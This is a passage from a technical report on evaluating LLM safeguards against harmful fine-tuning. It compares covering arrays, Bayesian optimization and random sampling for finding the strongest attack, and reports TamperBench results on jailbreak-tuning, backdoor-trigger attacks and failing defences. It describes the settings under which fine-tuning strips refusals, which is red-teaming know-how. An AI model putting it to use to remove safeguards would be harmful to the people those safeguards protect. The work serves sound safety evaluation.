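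Fractional factorial designs serve a different purpose, finding out which settings matter. The evaluator picks a low and a high level for each setting and runs part of the resulting grid. With five settings, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each setting and the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. Every run contributes to every estimate, which reduces noise. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the average of the eight runs with a setting at its high level and the average of the eight at its low level has a standard deviation of 0.1.

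Running a smaller fraction of the combinations can make effects impossible to tell apart. In the four runs with three switches, the third switch is on exactly when the first two differ, so its effect looks the same as an interaction between them. Two levels are also a poor choice for the learning rate. A very low rate leaves the safeguard in place and a very high one ruins the model, so an evaluator who tests only those two could conclude that the learning rate hardly matters. Screening is more useful for settings such as the schedule, but it estimates average effects, whereas the evaluator is looking for the highest score.

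### Whether the rule holds for fine-tuning

The interaction rule has a plausible explanation in software. Programs contain statements such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume above 300, do this", and a fault inside one appears whenever its conditions hold. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei tabulate 7,685 such conditions from aircraft software, of which about 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on at most three. Fine-tuning has no comparable statements linking learning rate to adapter rank. Its settings jointly determine a long series of small weight changes, so there is no particular reason why only two or three should matter at a time.

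In ordinary fine-tuning with adapters, pairs of settings interact. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the best learning rate rises and then falls as the batch size grows, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that it generally falls as the adapter rank increases. A list of tests that changes one setting at a time can miss such effects, which is a reason to cover at least the pairs.

There is also some evidence of interactions among more than two settings. Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained small neural networks four times in each of the 62,208 configurations of nine settings. Single settings and pairs explained little of the variation in the error, because a few extremely high errors arose only when several settings had particular values together. These errors were training failures, whereas an attacker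 wants training to succeed, and the networks were tiny compared with a language model. Still, these rare extremes depended on more settings than pairwise coverage would control.

An evaluator can measure interactions instead of assuming a value of t. Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *ExaTune*, define the interaction strength of two settings as

Ω₁₂ = max(0, η²₁₂ − η²₁ − η²₂),

where η²₁ is the share of the variance in scores that the average score at each level of setting 1 explains, η²₂ is the same for setting 2, and η²₁₂ is the share that the averages for each pair of levels explain. Suppose two settings have two levels each, and the four scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Each setting alone explains a third of the variance and the pair explains all of it, so Ω is one third. The definition assumes a full grid, which an evaluator could afford for two or three settings at a time. It also describes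 variation across the whole grid, and a single strong attack among a thousand weak ones would hardly change it.

Noise weakens the guarantee further. In most software tests, a faulty combination fails every time, but fine-tuning outcomes vary with the seed. The 42-run array includes each pair of learning rate and training length only once, so it can include the right pair and still miss the attack because of an unlucky seed. Running every configuration with five seeds would make this less likely but would take 210 runs. Making the seed a sixth factor wouldn't solve the problem, because seed 3 at one learning rate has no meaningful relation to seed 3 at another. Klein and Hutter also found that some configurations are noisier than others, so a fixed number of seeds will be too many for some and too few for others.

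Choosing the levels is a weak point even in software testing. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo recommend splitting a continuous variable into classes within which the program should behave alike, and they call the resulting tests only "pseudoexhaustive". Programmers can often find the class boundaries in the specification, but a learning rate has no specification, and its useful range may differ between models.

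Finally, one unsuitable level can stop a run from showing anything about its other settings. Suppose that only two of the seven learning rates are high enough to remove the safeguard and low enough to keep the model useful. Then 30 of the 42 runs can't succeed, whatever their other settings. The array still contains every pair of training length and adapter rank, but the evaluator learns nothing about pairs that were never run with a working learning rate. A few preliminary runs to find the working range would be a better use of the budget. The evaluator can then choose all the learning rates from that range. ACTS can also combine three-way coverage of the most important settings with pairwise coverage of the rest.

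### Results on machine-learning systems

Researchers have used covering arrays on machine-learning systems, though mostly to choose inputs or simulations. *FairSense* (2025) uses them to select configurations for long simulations of a system's fairness over time. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses them for the discrete features of driving scenes and a separate search for the continuous ones. It notes that testers usually add random tests because a fault may depend on more than t parameters. *STELLAR* (2026) compares methods for testing language models, one of which uses four-way combinations of prompt features.

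Fewer studies have applied combinatorial testing to training settings. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (2020) identifies only one earlier publication that did, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017). That study measured how much of the software the tests exercised and whether they caught artificial bugs, but not whether they found real ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization with Orthogonal Array Tuning*, looked for the best settings of small networks that classify sensor data. With four settings at three levels each, they ran 9 of the 81 combinations, averaged the results for each level, and then trained a final network with the best level of each setting. In all six comparisons, this network was more accurate than those found by random search and an adaptive method with nine runs each. In one, its accuracy was 92.5%, against 79.4%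 for random search and 71.8% for the adaptive method; in another, the three were within 0.1 percentage points. However, the final network was an extra run that the other methods didn't get. Choosing each level separately also works only when the settings interact weakly, since the learning rate that is best on average may be wrong for the chosen batch size.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) offers the most informative comparison because it ran every combination and could check what each method missed. It tested four models that answer questions about images, altering the image in 20 ways and the question in 20 ways, for 400 combinations. Among the questions that a model answered correctly under each alteration alone, between 21% and 61%, depending on the model, failed under at least one combination. Testing one change at a time had missed all of these failures.

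They then asked how many of these vulnerable questions each method would find with 25 of the 400 combinations. Random choice found 40% to 46% and pairwise arrays 51% to 57% on average. Starting with the most severe alterations found 61% to 68%. For every model, this was more than the best of 64 arrays found. Ordering the combinations by which ones had broken the other three models found 66% to 80%.

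Arrays therefore did better than chance but worse than even rough knowledge of where failures lie. That knowledge is harder to get for fine-tuning attacks because the most severe setting isn't necessarily the strongest. A learning rate that is too high destroys the abilities an attacker wants to keep. No published evaluation appears to have chosen fine-tuning attacks with a covering array, so it is unknown how arrays would compare with other methods on this problem. In the closest large benchmark, Hossain and colleagues instead searched for good settings separately for each combination of model and attack.

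## Searching adaptively for the strongest attack

A fixed list or covering array still includes low learning rates in its remaining runs even if the first ten show that these rates leave the safeguard intact. An adaptive search can instead concentrate on settings where attacks work. Bayesian optimization is a widely used method when each test is expensive.

### Bayesian optimization

The evaluator starts with a few random configurations and then repeats three steps until the budget runs out.

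1. Fit the surrogate model to all the scores so far. For each untried configuration, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
2. Rate each untried configuration with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful it would be as the next run.
3. Carry out the run with the highest rating and add its score to the data.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of all configurations as normally distributed and assumes that similar configurations have correlated scores. Suppose every configuration has a predicted score m with standard deviation s before any runs. After one run with score y, the predicted score of a configuration whose score has correlation ρ with that run's score becomes m + ρ(y − m), and its standard deviation becomes s√(1 − ρ²). With more runs, the calculation works the same way but uses a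 matrix of correlations.

The acquisition function has to balance exploitation, which means staying near the best runs so far, against exploration, which means trying configurations with uncertain scores. A common choice is the expected improvement,

EI(c) = E[max(H(c) − H⁺, 0)],

where H⁺ is the highest score so far. This is the average amount by which configuration c would beat the record, counting every failure to beat it as zero. If the prediction has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

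EI = (μ − H⁺) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − H⁺)/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. A higher prediction raises the expected improvement, and so does greater uncertainty.

For example, suppose m is 0.40, s is 0.20, and the first run scores 0.60. Three candidates for the second run differ in how similar they are to the first.

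| Candidate | Correlation with first run | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.60 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 37% | 0.031 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 31% | 0.032 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.017 |

The search narrowly chooses B, which is less likely than A to beat the record but would tend to beat it by more. If B then scores 0.70, that becomes the new record, and the surrogate raises its predictions for configurations similar to B. For example, if C has a correlation of 0.6 with B, C's predicted score rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and its standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.13.

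An adaptive search takes longer than a preset list of runs because each choice depends on earlier scores. With 40 machines, 40 one-hour runs take an hour if they are all chosen in advance, but 40 hours if each is chosen after the previous one finishes. As a compromise, most search software can choose several configurations at a time.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a version of Bayesian optimization that compares the settings of the good runs with those of the others instead of predicting scores directly. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, explains the procedure. The program sorts the runs by score and puts a small share, often 15%, into a better group. It then estimates how densely each group covers the space of settings by placing a small bell curve around each learning rate in the group and adding a broad component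 so that untried values keep some probability. Finally, it draws candidates from the better group's density, l(c), and runs the one with the highest ratio l(c)/g(c), where g(c) is the other group's density.

Suppose 3 of 20 runs are in the better group. If 2 of those 3 use a certain prompt format, and 4 of the other 17 do, the ratio for that format is (2/3)/(4/17), or about 2.8, before adding the broad component. The next run will probably use that format.

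Watanabe notes that this ratio ranks configurations by their probability of improvement, which is the chance of beating the score that separates the groups by any amount. If that score were 0.60 in the example above, this rule would choose A instead of B. TPE therefore tends to search close to runs that have already gone well. In one of Watanabe's demonstrations, on a mathematical test function, two versions of TPE had tried nothing near the best point after 50 evaluations. The more exploratory version found it after about 100 and the other after about 500. Fine-tuning scores may be easier to search than this function, but a search of 40 runs can still end before it reaches the best region.

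For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran Bayesian optimization with Optuna, a free software library for tuning training settings. They do not name the search method (Optuna calls it the "sampler"). According to Optuna's documentation, the library uses TPE for single-objective searches unless the user picks another method, so TamperBench very probably used TPE. With the default settings, the first ten trials of each search are random and only the rest are adaptive.

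The version of Optuna also matters. Before version 5, which was released in September 2026, after the TamperBench paper, Optuna's TPE estimated a separate density for each setting by default. Suppose strong attacks combine either a high learning rate with short training or a low learning rate with long training. The better group then contains both learning rates and both lengths, so separate densities favour all four combinations, though two are weak. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review of search methods, concludes that Gaussian processes do better than TPE when settings interact strongly. Since version 5, Optuna has modelled the settings jointly by default. Evaluators with an older version can turn on joint modelling, and probably should, because learning rate, batch size and adapter rank are known to interact.

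### Savings in tests of prompts

Earlier work on prompts provides evidence that adaptive search saves tests. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find as many different prompts as possible that draw offensive replies from chatbots, within a fixed number of queries. Their surrogate was a Gaussian process that used a numerical summary of each prompt to predict a classifier's offensiveness score for the reply. Their acquisition function was the expected improvement, with a penalty for prompts that resembled earlier successes.

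In the main test, each method could send 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B, a three-billion-parameter chatbot. When the methods chose from a million machine-written prompts, 0.8% of the prompts picked at random produced failures, compared with 10.3% of those picked by Bayesian optimization. Random choice would have needed about 13 times as many queries to find as many failures. With prompts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, the rates were 25.2% and 50.2%, so random choice would have needed only about twice as many queries. Of the five sets of prompts, Bayesian optimization's advantage was largest in the one where failures were rarest.

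Some of the saving did not require adaptive search. Lee and colleagues also ranked the prompts by how offensive the prompts themselves were and sent the top 20,000. On the provocative prompts, this rule succeeded 57.2% of the time, and Bayesian optimization with the same information succeeded 57.5% of the time. The gap was larger on the machine-written prompts, where the adaptive method succeeded 12.4% of the time and the ranking rule 7.8%. Another version of the adaptive method, which also replaced words in the prompts, reached 39.1% on the machine-written set, compared with 12.0% for the best rival method.

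The factor of 13 may not hold for fine-tuning attacks, because a surrogate with thousands of scores can make much better predictions than one with 40. Lee and colleagues also had a different aim. They counted failures, while an evaluator of fine-tuning attacks wants to find the strongest one. TamperBench doesn't settle the question, because it includes no random search with the same number of trials.

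### How TamperBench searches

The 21 models in TamperBench's main test have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. There are nine attacks:

- Two train on harmful examples, changing either all the weights or an adapter.
- One trains on the same harmful examples in French.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the harmful training examples. The jailbreak is a trigger phrase (backdoor), a particular style (style modulation) or a framing that sets the model's goals against each other (competing objectives).
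- Two train on harmless text, as a developer might do without meaning to weaken the safeguard.
- One, the embedding attack, leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt.

For every attack but the last, Hossain and colleagues ran a separate search of 40 trials on each model. That makes 320 runs per model and 6,720 in all. The search varied the learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, along with the training length, schedule, prompt format and, for adapters, the rank. The optimizer, the batch size of 16 and the set of 1,350 training examples stayed fixed.

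After each trial, StrongREJECT measured the attacked model's harmfulness. In this test, a language model grades replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the attacked model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. A set of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, measured general ability. The result for each model and attack is the highest harmfulness score among the trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

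Every model had at least one attack that scored above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The table gives the mean result across models for the six fine-tuning attacks that use harmful data.

| Attack | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| All weights | 0.82 |
| Adapter | 0.81 |
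| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| French examples | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

The competing-objectives attack was the strongest for 14 of the 21 models. But once the search had tuned each attack, the attacks' averages differed by only 0.08. An evaluator with few runs might therefore do better to tune two or three of these attacks well than to run all six untuned. Training on harmless text also raised harmfulness with little loss of ability.

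A model can score lower because its harmful answers are less specific and convincing, even if its safeguard is no stronger. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. After the attacks, they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

The scores also depend on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a smaller model trained for grading, the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. A threshold such as 0.74 therefore means little unless the evaluator names the grader.

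### Tests of defences

Of the five defended models, all released by the defences' developers, only TAR's had a clearly lower worst case than the undefended model, at 0.12 below the latter's 0.88. But the defence had also reduced the model's general ability. Before any attack, it scored 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but it still scored only 24% when a language model graded the answers by their meaning.

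Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The results are average harmfulness scores under malicious attacks.

| Defence | Method | Result after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces the effect that a step of harmful training would have | Within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| CRL | Groups the internal representations of harmful prompts together | Within 0.04 on two models |
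| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons that respond to harmful requests | Within 0.04 on two models |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Within 0.04 on two models |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attackers | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, unchanged on two |
| CTRL | Rewrites the training data to be more predictable | At least 0.70, with Llama exam scores of 7–9% |
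| T-Vaccine | Disturbs selected layers during safety training | At least 0.70, with Llama exam scores of 7–9% |

These are mostly clear failures, but they do not all count equally against the original defences. For most of the seven, the researchers first confirmed in a simpler test that their version gave some protection. They could not confirm this for RSN-Tune, even with its developers' own code, so its failure is weak evidence of the search's strength.

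Because several of the defences were meant for a weaker attacker, Hossain and colleagues also tried an adapter attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences against it. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After the full adapter attack, scores were still 0.82 or higher with both defences on all three models. A claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B might therefore hold if it is restricted to the weaker attacker.

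The finding that the defences fail is more stable than their ranking. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet, apparently the same defence as CRL, as the leading one, but the final paper omits this conclusion. The choice of grader may explain the change. Under malicious attacks, the released CRL model averages 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76 with the small grader, but both average 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini.

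### Larger models, more data and one attack without a search

Size alone gave no protection in tests by Hossain and colleagues, at least up to 70 billion parameters. After 30 trials of the adapter attack with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families reached 0.81 and 0.83. In a 30-trial search with the competing-objectives attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

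Another experiment varied choices that the main search had held fixed. Each version of the search ran 70 trials of the adapter attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 64 examples and the usual optimizer, the best trials scored around 0.63. Adding two more optimizers to the search did not improve the results, and the best trials still used the usual one. This supports leaving the optimizer fixed, though each optimizer may need its own range of learning rates, and the same 70 trials had to cover a larger space.

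Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores to around 0.7, with a similar loss of ability. A search over training settings can't find an attack that needs different data, however thorough the search is. TamperBench's 40 trials approach the worst case for one fixed set of 1,350 examples, and a richer set might give higher scores.

Hossain and colleagues used settings from an earlier paper for the embedding attack instead of searching for stronger ones, because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Forty trials would have taken as much compute as 280 to 320 fine-tuning runs, nearly doubling the total per model. The attack's mild results on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters are therefore not comparable with the other attacks' results. A fairer comparison would give each attack the same amount of compute, which would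 have allowed about five trials of the embedding attack.

### Trials that break the utility constraint

TamperBench maximizes harmfulness alone during its search and applies the 10% limit only afterward. If a high learning rate makes a model both compliant and incoherent, the trial may still enter TPE's better group, and the next candidates will resemble it. The search can then use many of its trials on attacks that the limit excludes, and the reported result may come from one of the ten random trials at the start.

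When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, most visibly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. For these models, the search had found stronger attacks outside the 10% limit, but its design did not steer it towards equally strong attacks within it. Some of the reported scores may therefore be too low.

A constrained search uses a second surrogate to predict general ability. It multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the configuration meets the limit:

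EI(c) × P(U(c) ≥ 0.9 U₀).

In the earlier example, B had a slightly higher expected improvement than A. If A has a 90% chance of meeting the limit and B only 50%, multiplying each expected improvement by that chance gives 0.027 for A and 0.016 for B, so the search chooses A. This requires no extra measurements, because TamperBench already tests both harmfulness and ability after every trial.

Optuna has supported this since before version 5. The user supplies a number that is positive when a trial breaks the constraint, here 0.9U₀ − U. OptunaHub, a site for add-ons, also offers c-TPE, a version of TPE for constrained problems.

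A multi-objective search instead looks for every configuration that no other beats on both harmfulness and ability. The evaluator can then change the limit afterwards without new runs. But the search also uses runs on models that stay able and harmless, and on models that comply but are useless to an attacker. Adding constraints can reduce this waste. In a demonstration by Optuna's developers, constraints greatly reduced the number of multi-objective trials that violated them, and the searches with and without constraints both came close to the best trade-offs. When the evaluator has declared a 10% limit in advance, a constrained search with a single objective is probably the better use of a small budget.

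### The sampling error of 560 questions

The strongest permitted attacks may well lie close to the limit on lost ability, where a small measurement error can change whether a trial counts. Suppose a model answers 45% of the exam questions correctly before the attack, or 252 out of 560. An attack is allowed to lower that by up to 4.5 percentage points, or 25 questions. The standard error of the model's accuracy is √(0.45 × 0.55/560), about 2.1 points.

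Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the error, because only questions whose answers change between right and wrong affect the difference. If d is the share of such questions and Δ is the change in accuracy, the standard error of the change is √((d − Δ²)/560). With d at 20% and Δ at 4.5 points, this is 1.9 points, which is still large next to a limit of 4.5. A model that has lost 14% of its ability would pass the check about 17% of the time, and one that has lost only 6% would fail it about as often. The reported maximum can come from a trial that passed by luck.

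The problem is worse for models with low scores. The released TAR model starts at 18%, so its limit is 1.8 points, or about ten questions. Even if only 10% of its answers change, the standard error is 1.3 points. The Llama models with CTRL or T-Vaccine start below the 10% expected from guessing, so for them the constraint hardly measures ability.

One remedy is to retest the few best trials on more questions, which needs no further training. Four times as many questions would halve the error.

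MMLU-Pro is also only a proxy for what an attacker wants. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. An attack that fails the MMLU-Pro check has therefore usually damaged the model more widely. But these figures don't show that an attack that passes leaves the other abilities intact, so tests with written answers are still needed.

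### When the search finds nothing

The main objection to adaptive search is that a failed search doesn't put a simple limit on the share of configurations that could succeed, as independent random runs would, because each run depends on the ones before it. If 30 of 40 runs cluster around one learning rate, the search provides strong evidence about nearby rates but weak evidence about the rest of the space.

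Suppose 5% of randomly drawn configurations are strong attacks, and results from nearby configurations give no sign of them. TPE's ten random starting trials would all miss the strong attacks 60% of the time, and its later trials might then settle around a mediocre configuration and never reach them. Forty random runs would all miss them only 13% of the time. Adaptive search saves runs when moderately good attacks lie near very good ones, but it can do worse than random search when the strong attacks are isolated.

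A Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty of its prediction for every untried configuration, and an evaluator could try to use these estimates to bound the strength of untried attacks. The bound would depend on how quickly the correlation between scores is assumed to fall as configurations get further apart. If strong attacks occupy a narrow range of learning rates, a Gaussian process fitted to 40 scores that seem to vary smoothly may wrongly predict weak attacks in that range, with little uncertainty.

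Showing that a safeguard can be broken doesn't require a bound on the strongest attack, because one success refutes a claim of resistance. TamperBench's main finding, that for every model at least one attack scored above 0.74, would still be true if the search had ignored most of the search space. The search also reasonably imitates what attackers would do, since they can use the same free software.

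The reply doesn't apply to low scores or to comparisons between models. Booster's 0.07 on Qwen3-8B under the weakened attack may reflect real resistance or a search that started badly. An evaluator can repeat the search from a different random start, and Watanabe prefers several independent searches when the budget is ample. If three searches all end near 0.07, a bad start is an unlikely explanation, though all three tend to stay near their early successes. Stopping weak runs early could free up budget for the repeats, if early scores predict final ones.

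An evaluator who wants both a strong attack and a bound can start with more random runs. If the evaluator draws the first 30 of 100 runs independently from a declared distribution, and fixes that number in advance, those 30 support a bound on their own. The adaptive search can still use their scores to choose the other 70.

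## Sampling at random and bounding what was missed

If an evaluator draws 30 attack runs independently from a declared distribution and all 30 fail, they can say with 95% confidence that another draw from that distribution has at most a 9.5% chance of succeeding. Of the six approaches, only random sampling supports such a bound without assumptions about how scores vary between configurations. For example, even if every run in a covering array fails, a large share of the remaining configurations could still succeed.

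Each draw should randomize everything the attacker could vary, including the training examples and the seed. The size of the space then doesn't affect the bound. Thirty failed runs give an upper bound of 9.5% whether the space has 1,008 configurations or includes more than 10^110 training sets. But the runs have to be independent. Six configurations with five seeds each don't count as 30 draws, because the five runs of a weak configuration will probably all fail together.

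### The bound after n failed runs

Let p be the probability that one random run succeeds, meaning that it passes a harmfulness threshold and meets the utility constraint. The probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p grows. At confidence 1 − α, the evaluator can rule out every p for which this probability is below α. The largest remaining p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

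If 40 runs all fail, then with 95% confidence p, the share of runs that would succeed, is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. If the true share were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success. In the grid of 5,040 runs, each equally likely to be drawn, a 7.2% share means that about 360 attacks could still succeed.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The statistician Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise consider an operation safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

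Engineers use the same calculation in reverse to decide how many tests they need. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, give the number of runs that limits the share to ε with confidence 1 − δ as

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε and δ both at 5%, this is 59 runs, a number well known in nuclear safety, where analysts run a reactor simulation 59 times with random inputs and treat the highest result as an upper limit for 95% of outcomes. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this limit tends to be well above the true 95th percentile. In one of their tests, the limit was 2.313 and the true value was 1.645.

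The same formula applies if the evaluator sets the threshold after the runs, at the highest observed score. If the best of 40 random runs scores 0.42, then with 95% confidence at most 7.2% of draws would score higher.

A developer who only wants to claim that successful attacks are rare can still do so after seeing a few, but needs more runs. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) gives a Bayesian version of the calculation, in which 57 runs without a violation support a 5% upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence. With one violation, the same limit requires 92 runs, and with two it requires 123.

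The rate of successful attacks can be bounded among all draws or only among those that meet the utility constraint. Suppose that 28 of 40 random runs keep enough general ability and none of those 28 is harmful enough to count. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 7.2% of all draws are successful attacks. Among draws that meet the constraint, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/28), or 10.1%. Chen and Zhou (1999), in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms*, recommend bounding the rate among draws that meet the constraint and suggest sampling until there are enough of them. If 70% of draws meet it, getting 40 valid runs takes about 57 draws on average. This second limit is more relevant to an attacker who already knows how to avoid ruining the model.

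### What an attacker with several tries could achieve

A limit of 7.2% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting in the largest p that n failed runs allow gives

1 − α^(k/n).

The limit on an attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the attacker's budget to the tester's. After 40 failed test runs, an attacker who makes 10 draws from the same distribution could have a chance of success as high as 53%. If the attacker also makes 40 draws, the limit is 95%.

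| Attacker's draws | Highest chance after 40 failed runs | Failed runs needed for below 50% | Failed runs needed for below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5 | 59 |
| 5 | 31% | 22 | 293 |
| 10 | 53% | 44 | 585 |
| 40 | 95% | 173 | 2,337 |

The evaluator therefore needs about 4.3 failed runs per attacker draw to bring the limit below 50%, and about 58 to bring it below 5%. If each run takes one hour, an attacker who spends ten hours gets ten draws, and bringing the limit below 5% takes 585 runs, or more than three weeks on one machine.

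These figures are upper limits, and the actual chance is probably lower. If the evaluator makes n draws and the attacker makes k, the best of all n + k runs is equally likely to be any one of them, so it belongs to the attacker with probability k/(n + k). An attacker with 10 draws beats the best score from an evaluator's 40 draws 20% of the time, and with equal budgets the attacker wins 50% of the time. Pál and Makai see the 50% figure as a serious weakness of the nuclear method, because an analyst who repeats the analysis has an even chance of finding a worse result than the first. In their simulation, 224 of 1,000 repeats exceeded the first maximum, fewer than half because that maximum happened to be unusually high.

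The best figure to report depends on how readers will use it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. For example, multiplying 53% by the expected number of attackers would treat an extreme possibility as a forecast. Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which updates a prior distribution for p with the test results. With a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely, the attacker's chance with 10 draws after 40 failures is 10/51, about 20%. Another standard prior, which favours values near 0 and 1, gives 10.5%. They therefore recommend a prior based on actual knowledge, such as how often random attacks have broken similar safeguards. Few evaluators have published such rates, so the 53% limit is easier to defend if the report explains what it means.

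### Graded scores and the tuning curve

Counting successes and failures ignores how strong each attack was. Let F(y) be the probability that one random run scores at most y. The best of k runs scores at most y only if all k of them do, so

P(best of k ≤ y) = F(y)^k.

A tuning curve plots the typical best score against k. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to compare language-processing models fairly, since a model can look better just because its developers tried more settings. In one of the paper's comparisons, a simple classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than 10 random trials, but lower with more. Similarly, one safeguard could hold up better than another against an attacker who makes three attempts but worse against an attacker who makes thirty.

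The "typical" best score can be the mean or the median. Suppose 10% of random runs score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2. The chance that every run scores 0.2 is 0.9^6, or 53%, for six runs and 48% for seven. The median best score is therefore 0.2 for up to six runs and 0.8 from seven onward. The mean for six runs is 0.48, a score no attacker would get. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) recommends the median partly because it is easier to interpret, since half of all attackers with that budget would do better and half worse.

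An evaluator can use n random runs to estimate the curve for every k up to n. Dodge and colleagues replace F(y) with the share of observed scores at or below y. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate of the mean is too low on average. For example, if five runs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, this method estimates the mean best of two runs as 0.488, because it allows the same run to count twice. Averaging the higher score over all ten pairs of different runs gives 0.52, and this second method is unbiased. In an evaluation of safeguards, the first method's bias makes attacks look weaker than they are.

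Even an unbiased estimate can mislead when it is based on few runs. Lourie and colleagues compared two text classifiers using two separate samples of 25 random trials. One classifier overtook the other after 13 or 20 trials in the first sample, depending on the estimation method, but never did in the second. Nothing in either pair of curves indicated that the data were too sparse.

### Why the bootstrap fails

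The bootstrap is a common way to measure such uncertainty. The analyst draws a new sample of n scores from the n observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. This works well for averages, but *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) lists the maximum of a sample among the cases where the bootstrap fails.

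No resample can contain a score higher than the highest observed one, so the bootstrap cannot account for attacks stronger than the evaluator's best. A resample of 40 scores includes that best score 64% of the time, since the chance of leaving it out is (39/40)^40. As n grows, this share approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, rather than zero, so collecting more data does not fix the problem. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves that much smaller resamples solve it when n is very large, but this is little help with 40 runs.

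Tang and colleagues measured the error in simulations where they knew the true curve. From 50 runs, they built bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true mean best score 95% of the time. For the best of 20 runs, the intervals contained it only about 70% of the time.

### Confidence bands for the whole curve

Lourie and colleagues found a method that does reach its stated confidence. It relies on the ranks of the scores and has three steps.

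1. Sort the n scores. For the i-th lowest score, the value of F has a known distribution, Beta(i, n + 1 − i), whatever the scores themselves look like. It gives an interval for F at each score.
2. Widen the intervals just enough that all of them are correct at once with the chosen probability, such as 80%.
3. Raise the limits to the power k and find where they cross 0.5. This gives an upper and a lower limit for the median best of k runs.

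To test the method, they trained two language models 1,024 times each with random settings and fitted a smooth distribution to each model's scores. They then drew 1,024 simulated samples of 48 runs and found that the band contained the entire true curve as often as the stated confidence levels said it should.

Better-known methods place a band of constant width around the observed shares. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a half-width of

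√(ln(2/α) / 2n),

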